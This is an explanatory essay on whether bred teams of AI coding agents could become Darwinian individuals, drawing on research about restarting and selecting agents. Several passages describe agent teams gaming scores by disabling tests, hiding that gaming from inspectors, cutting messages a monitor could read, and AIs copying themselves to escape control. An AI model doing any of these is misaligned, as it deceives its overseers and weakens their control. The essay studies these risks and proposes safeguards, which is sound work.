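The contents of the files come closer to being under selection than the teams do. A lesson in the shared document could reach every later team, while team 4's recommendation reached none of the next three. A note's success can therefore depend on where an agent happened to write it as well as on whether it is useful. Agents also keep some changes to the code and abandon others. Neither process requires teams to compete.

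### Restarting agents without selecting them

Engineers also restart agents for reasons unrelated to breeding. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how each agent ran in an endless loop. When an agent finished a task, the loop started a new session with an empty context window, and the new agent had to work out the state of the project from the files.

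The agents had no supervisor and coordinated through those files. They shared a store of code and kept progress notes, which often listed approaches that had failed. To claim a task, an agent created a small text file named after it, and the software then made any other agent choose a different task. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

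That is an average of about 125 sessions for each of the 16 places in the team. The agents restarted separately, so the team as a whole never reset and lasted while its members came and went. Each session had one successor in its loop, whether its work was excellent or poor. Carlini's team is thus a clearer case of persistence without descent than Evolving Agent Teams, where the supervisor at least separates one team from the next.

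Restarting can improve results even without selection. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had single agents rebuild existing programs until progress was slow. They then ran two continuations from the same code, one that kept the conversation and one that cleared it every three hours but kept the files. The cleared version led over the first hour in all six comparisons, across three programs and two models. By the end, the scores were close in five of the six.

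In the sixth, the continued session spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes and passed no additional tests in six hours. A fresh session read the same notes and the manual, checked the program more broadly, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. The earlier conversation seems to have kept the agent in the continued session working on a problem that no longer mattered.

How much a restart helps also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers added resets to the software around it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets as an example of a design choice that can become outdated as models improve.

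A reset can also discard most of the files. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four agents that could see one another's solutions to a problem. From time to time, the program deleted every conversation and every solution except the best one, and all four agents started again from that solution. Tan and colleagues also took agents that had stopped making much progress on a programming-contest puzzle and compared how they did over 30 more attempts each, with or without such a reset.

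| Agents | Average gain without a reset | Average gain with a reset |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four agents working separately | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, and the team's gains after a reset varied widely. Resets also cut the cost by a third to a half, since long conversations are expensive to process. They seem to work by leading agents to make larger changes. In the first ten attempts, agents typically changed 40 lines at a time after a reset and 6 without one.

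This resembles FunSearch wiping an island and restarting it from one program, but there is only one island here, so the team has no rivals. Only the agents' solutions compete to start the next round. The team also restarts with the same instructions every time, so its design doesn't change.

These results suggest that when a system resets and respawns its teams, the restarts alone may explain a rise in scores from cycle to cycle. A control that copies randomly chosen teams should therefore restart them as often as the system does.

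### Adding a choice between copies

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) adds selection to the restarts. Four agents begin by working separately on the same research or engineering problem. After a while, the program keeps the agent with the best solution and lets it continue alone. One-third of the way through the budget, and again at two-thirds, the program copies the remaining agent's files into four workspaces and starts a new agent with an empty context window in each. It runs all four and keeps only the best.

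Cai and colleagues tested the restarts and the copying, separately and together, on 11 tasks, with scores scaled to be comparable across tasks. A single uninterrupted run averaged 0.45. Clearing the conversation without making copies raised this to 0.55, and choosing among copies that kept the conversation raised it to 0.57. Doing both raised it to 0.71. This gain of 0.26 is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 0.22, possibly because agents with empty context windows try more varied ideas, which gives the program more to choose from.

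In the bug-fixing example, selection achieved nothing when all the teams had the same configuration, because they differed only by luck. In fork-and-flush, the four agents also have the same design and start from identical files. But the program copies the files as they stand at the end of a round, so a lucky idea passes to all the agents in the next one. Early luck can have lasting effects. Eight separate runs of one agent on the same puzzle finished with best scores between 68.3 and 100, and extra computing did little to close the gaps.

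Fork-and-flush therefore selects a body of work. The winning files contain a good solution to one problem, and the agents that inherit them have a head start on that problem only. Each branch also has only one agent. The method would select among agent teams if each branch had its own team and the teams differed in design.

### From a series to a population

Rainey makes a similar point about businesses, which vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. He suggests that AI could change this if a firm's routines, training and ways of making decisions were stored in AI systems that people could copy elsewhere. The copies could recruit new staff and found new firms that resembled the old one. Market competition could then favour the firms best at producing others like themselves. Rainey calls his analysis of humans and AI speculative, but agent teams are already easy to copy because a team's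 design and files fit in a folder.

Evolving Agent Teams could become a breeding system if the operator ran several series at once. Suppose four teams with different designs each had their own copy of the kernel project. Every evening, the operator would end the two worst teams and copy each of the others into two folders. The supervisor could then make a small change to each copy. Each team would have either two descendants or none, depending on its results. The copying is essential because if the operator only ended the worst series without replacing it, there would soon be one series left and nothing more to select.

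The supervisor would also have to limit how much it redesigns the teams. If it redesigned every team from scratch each evening, the winners' designs would have no influence on the next day's teams, and the winners' descendants would inherit only files.

Those files also allow a team with a poor design to win if it inherits a good kernel. Suppose one design starts with a kernel at 0.50 of expert speed and improves it by 0.05 a day, while another starts at 0.40 and improves it by 0.08. The slower improver stays ahead for the first three days. An operator who ranked the teams by kernel speed each evening would eliminate the better design. The operator could prevent this by starting all the teams from the same kernel each morning, or by ranking them by how much they improved their kernels.

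Even then, selection could discard work that the supervisor kept. Right after the first redesign, the team with the Disciplinarian had a slower kernel than the single agent before it, so ranking by speed would have eliminated the team and, with it, the first correct WGMMA kernel. The supervisor kept that work because it could see why a slower kernel was progress. An operator who ranked teams only by speed would have to wait much longer before each reset to give such a team a chance.

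## Whether teams bred by people can be Darwinian individuals

An operator who bred agent teams would choose how to score them, copy them and decide who redesigns them. This much control may seem to rule out natural selection, or at least to prevent a team from becoming something like an organism. In 2026, biologists and philosophers debated a broader version of this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

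The dispute began in April with *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and their abstract distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, as the operator of the bug-fixing teams does. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small ecosystem in which parasites evolved without anyone scoring the programs.

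Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect ecosystems to produce cheating and deception, but they don't think breeding is safe either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape control. The three therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

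The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in July, in the letter *Domesticated, not feral*, that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the argument at greater length. One of its examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-revising coding agents on which the baseline for Group-Evolving Agents was modelled. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that its agents become parents largely by doing well on coding tests that people chose, so the process is still breeding.

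They also disagree about AI systems that anyone can download and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think selection by so many different users looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the dog breeds, and that their varied aims make it less likely that every line will end up with the same harmful traits. This is reassuring only if the aims do vary. If a thousand operators all rank their agent teams by cost, they push the teams in the same direction as a single operator would.

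Both sides accept that breeding can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they disagree about which traits it will produce. Neither asks whether a bred group of agents could count as a Darwinian individual.

### Three scales for groups

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. They use Godfrey-Smith's method of placing populations on several scales, such as how accurate copying is and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. They give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. They place AI systems far from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution because people guide both the changes and the selection.

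Godfrey-Smith's three further scales for groups that reproduce measure how narrow the bottleneck between generations is, how sharply the group separates its reproductive parts from the rest, and how integrated it is. Integration covers division of labour, how much the parts depend on one another, and the boundary around the whole. Most animals score high on all three because they start as a single cell, only their eggs or sperm can give rise to offspring, and their organs can't live apart. A buffalo herd that splits in two scores low on all three.

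A respawned agent team meets the bottleneck criterion well. Besides making a group's members alike, a bottleneck makes each generation develop again from the beginning, so a small change in the founder can affect the whole body. Starting a team from a configuration has this second effect even if the configuration describes four different agents. The old team's conversations are gone, and a change to one communication rule alters how the whole new team works from the start. The bottleneck widens if the operator also saves memory files and half-finished work, because the new team then partly continues the old one.

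The team's high score for the separation of reproductive parts is misleading. Running agents never start new teams, since the operator copies only the stored configuration. This looks stricter than the separation in any animal, but agents in these teams never had the ability to reproduce alone. An animal's non-reproductive cells descend from cells that did have this ability, and evolution removed it. The separation in teams is also not secure. EvoMAS can put one agent's prompt into another team's design during crossover, and an agent that writes to a saved memory file changes what the next team inherits.

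Integration is the weakest of the three. Some teams have a real division of labour, and Hwang and colleagues showed how much can depend on which model fills which role. But a model that works in one team can work equally well in thousands of others, and its developer decides which version to keep for reasons that have little to do with any one team. The parts of an agent team therefore keep changing and spreading separately. That is enough to disqualify the team as a Darwinian individual in the narrow sense, though it is still far closer to being one than a herd is.

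### People do the selecting

Darwin didn't see a sharp division between artificial and natural selection, although someone could object that choosing teams by script is only the former. He opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and farmers so that readers would more easily accept the same process in nature. *The causes of COVID-19*, a 2026 paper on evolution and public health, cites the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is one type of natural selection.

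Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. They object that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, then relies on a narrower one, blind selection, to predict that the systems will be selfish. Breeders have often selected for the opposite of selfishness. For example, dogs that attacked people left fewer offspring because their owners killed them or stopped breeding them.

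The fact that people breed the teams therefore doesn't rule out selection on teams or stop them from being individuals. A greyhound, which is also bred by people, is as much an individual as a wolf. But who does the selecting matters for predicting which traits will spread.

### Designers change the teams on purpose

Foresight is a more serious problem. The meta-model in EvoMAS, for example, changes a design to correct a particular failure. Boudry and Friederich point out that such changes can be much larger than most mutations, and that engineers also copy good ideas from one line to another. When many lines exchange ideas, it becomes hard to tell which line a team descends from, and selection has less variation to act on.

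Lewontin's conditions don't require random variation, so designed changes are compatible with selection. But those changes can make selection irrelevant. Suppose the bug-fixing teams fix an average of 30 bugs on Monday, and a supervisor redesigns the winners' descendants, which fix an average of 45 on Tuesday. If the descendants of randomly chosen teams would also have averaged 45 after a redesign, selection contributed nothing to the improvement. If they would have averaged 41, selection contributed 4 of the 15 additional fixes.

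Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this situation for single AI programs. Each program designs its successors, while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. Harris uses the Price equation to divide the change in any trait into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. In biology, the second part tends to work weakly against selection because random mutations are mostly harmful and usually small. When programs design their offspring, this part can be large and can work for or against selection.

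A program's current success is then a poor predictor of how many descendants it will have in later generations. Suppose a brittle design leaves three descendants that each leave one, while a robust design leaves two descendants that each leave two. The brittle design leads by 3 to 2 after one cycle but trails by 3 to 4 after two. Harris measures long-term success with the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation.

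In this model, average fitness doesn't have to rise and can even shrink towards zero. But it approaches the best reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. An operator can do something similar by always keeping a few exact copies of the best configurations alongside the redesigned ones. But the model leaves out communication between AI systems, so it can't represent what happens inside a team.

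When people redesign teams with foresight, they weaken the case that selection acts on teams to the extent that the redesign erases differences between the winners' and losers' descendants. The teams can still be individuals, just as a plant is still an individual after a laboratory edits its genes.

### When the operator stops

A bred team has no further descendants once its operator stops running the script. Maize similarly depends on people to sow it, because its ripe ears hold their seeds so tightly. Yet farmers have selected maize for thousands of years, and every plant is an individual. So needing outside help to reproduce doesn't, by itself, rule out selection or individuality.

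If farmers abandoned a field of maize, the cells in each plant would not start to evolve as competitors, because the plant's own development prevents it. In an agent team, the script both groups the agents and copies the team, and nothing in the team would do either if the script stopped. Endogenization, in which the team takes over these functions itself, has therefore not happened. This is a reason not to call the team a Darwinian individual, but not a reason to deny that selection acts on teams while the script runs.

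A team might be able to free itself from its operator. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich regard control over reproduction as the mark of domestication, so they would say that such systems had gone feral.

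But even if agents could copy themselves, the team might not benefit. If copying took an hour, one agent could become 16 in four hours. In the same time, a team of four whose members had to be copied one at a time would produce only one new team. Unless agents did much better in teams than alone, selection would shift from teams to agents. Escape from the operator could therefore end selection on teams instead of completing the team's development into an individual.

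### What a team's score would favour

Copying whole teams based on their joint results should favour cooperation within each team, because claim-jumpers lower their own team's score. The experiments with cloned robots and DeepMind's apple-picking agents support this reasoning, although neither copied a whole mixed team. The closest evidence from language models comes from Kumar and colleagues, who evolved a constitution that made a society of agents much more productive.

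Cooperation within the team may not benefit the operator, because a joint score rewards any teamwork that raises it, including teamwork that misleads whoever keeps the score. The same evolved constitution almost ended communication between the agents. This was efficient and involved no deception, but it would leave very few messages for a human monitor to read.

The most direct way for a team to mislead the operator is to game the score. Suppose the script counts a bug as fixed when its test passes. An honest team fixes 30 bugs, while another fixes 28 and disables the tests for 8 more, so the script credits it with 36. If teams leave copies in proportion to their scores, the gaming team leaves 20% more descendants despite fixing two fewer bugs.

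*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically why more searching doesn't solve this problem. In its model, individuals choose between two actions, and chance determines which one succeeds in each generation. Those who chose the other action leave no offspring. If one action succeeds 90% of the time, a line grows fastest in the long run when 90% of its members choose that action. A line whose members all chose it would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

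Lo and Zhao then let individuals generate variants of themselves and keep the best, as judged by an evaluator with the wrong target. More variants bring the line to that target sooner, but not to the right one. If the evaluator's target is 60% instead of 90%, the line ends up with a loss in growth, measured in logarithms, of

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

per generation. It typically grows only about 80% as fast as it could, however many variants it tries. Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps only slowly. Bred teams might never get that correction, because their number of descendants depends on the score itself.

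Gaming helps a team get selected only while the operator doesn't notice, so selection could also favour concealment. In a simple version of Harris's model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its ability to deceive the people who judge it, and evolution increases both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. That would help against a team that writes persuasive reports, but it would not stop a team from disabling tests, since a count of passing tests is already objective.

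In the example above, gaming teams lose their advantage if the operator inspects more than one team in six, chosen at random, and deletes any that disabled tests. If inspectors miss half of the gaming teams they check, the operator has to inspect more than one team in three. Imperfect inspection also favors teams whose gaming is harder to detect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar argument about controls on reproduction, which they compare to antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria.

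Boudry doubts that anything of this kind is under way, because a Darwinian account would need deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and so far AI companies have tended to retrain models that appear to deceive. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* adds that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies, so its behaviour only appears deceptive. That may be right about a chatbot, but in a breeding programme the operator copies teams according to their scores, so a team's descendants depend on what the evaluator believes about its work. Deception could then spread even if no agent wanted anything.

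Rare failures are harder to breed out than common ones. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. If a design causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 test runs will not reveal it. Boudry replies that breeders judged plants and animals by their outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but Boudry and Friederich also mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. It is easier to discard a poisonous potato than to undo what a team of agents has done on other people's computers.

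### Safety can depend on a team's organisation

Selection can change how safe teams are only if their descendants inherit something that affects safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, provide good evidence that a team's organisation affects safety. They compared single agents with teams whose members all used the same model. In the usual team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers each wrote one part and couldn't message one another.

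One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the cost limit allowed for only 14 treatments, which could catch at most half of the cases.

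To save money, teams tended to sacrifice more patients than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. The pattern was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't use a team's model, or its behavior on another task, to predict how safe the team will be.

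Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did discover this. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but in the news task they consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models.

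Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy combined a document from the manager setting out the whole system's safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer who had authority to change any file. Across all the models, a safety lead alone raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, and the lead and document together raised it by 32. Single agents scored 24 points higher than the ordinary team.

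Both remedies come from a few lines of instructions. The software that ran these teams reads their roles, prompts, tools and connections from one file, so a script that copied the file would also copy the safety lead. Teams can therefore differ in a feature that affects safety and pass it on to their descendants, as selection requires.

Whether the safety lead would spread depends on how the breeder weights safety against cost. Srinivasan and colleagues score safety as the share of sepsis cases caught, and cost from 1, if the program treats nobody, to 0, if it treats everyone. Each treatment lowers the cost score by 1/100, and each case caught raises the safety score by 1/28. A breeder who added the two scores would favour programs that treat any patient whose chance of sepsis is above 28%. If cost counted three times as much as safety, the threshold would rise to 84%.

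Ranking by cost alone would select against the lead in safety. Catching 26% more of the 28 cases means at least seven more treatments, which lowers the cost score by about 0.07, and the extra cases caught would not improve the team's rank. But ranking by safety alone would favour a program that treats all 100 patients, which would catch every case without distinguishing the sick from the healthy.

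The experiments cover only Anthropic's models and tasks that force a choice between two goals. They also use the single agent's behaviour as the standard. That is reasonable when the alternative is more missed sepsis, but a single agent isn't always right. The experiments show that organisation can make a large difference, but they don't show how large it would be in ordinary work.

### Breeding safer teams

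Selection is worth trying as a way to make teams safer. Changing a team's organisation is much cheaper than retraining a model, and the safety lead role shows that a small change can be enough. People thought of that role, but a search could try thousands of others, including combinations that work only with certain models. Scoring whole teams would also reveal failures that tests of single agents miss.

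The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that competition did not make aircraft or nuclear reactors steadily more dangerous, because passengers, regulators and courts penalised accidents. By the same reasoning, operators could breed safe teams if unsafe ones reliably had fewer descendants. But Boudry and Friederich do not equate domestication with safety, since people also breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

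The case against rests on how hard it is to select reliably against unsafe teams. Müller and colleagues stress the trade-off between usefulness and controllability. Boudry answers that decades of selection for stronger chess programs haven't made them harder to control. But a chess program can affect only the moves on a board. Agent teams edit files, run tests and use computers, sometimes including the ones that produce their scores, so greater skill gives them more ways to influence the result.

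Diffusion of responsibility suggests a hazard that can arise without power-seeking or deception. Suppose an operator tries to breed safer teams by penalising teams for every safety problem they report. A team that never tests its finished program will have nothing to report, so it will beat a careful team that finds and reports problems. After a few cycles, the records could show no problems because no team was checking for them any more. The operator can avoid this by having outsiders test the work and by giving teams credit for problems they find themselves. The outsiders' tests should also change each cycle so that designs can't adapt to them.

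The risks also change if the operator lets teams run parts of the cycle, such as writing the tests, choosing their successors or starting new teams. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. For agent teams, one could record how many new teams start without a person's approval and how much of each score comes from tests the teams can't alter.

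None of these researchers bred agent teams over many cycles and measured whether they became safer or more deceptive. Harris and Lo and Zhao offer theory, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared designs without breeding them. A fairly simple experiment could test the question directly. The experimenter would start with equal numbers of teams with and without a safety lead and breed them under three rules: by cost alone, by cost and reported problems, and by cost and the results of outside tests. A fourth population, with parents chosen at random, would serve as the control. After each cycle, the experimenter would use hidden tests, which never affected the scores, to measure how much harm the teams' work would cause. If teams bred on reported problems came to report fewer of them while the hidden tests revealed as many as before, or more, this would show that selection had favoured concealment.
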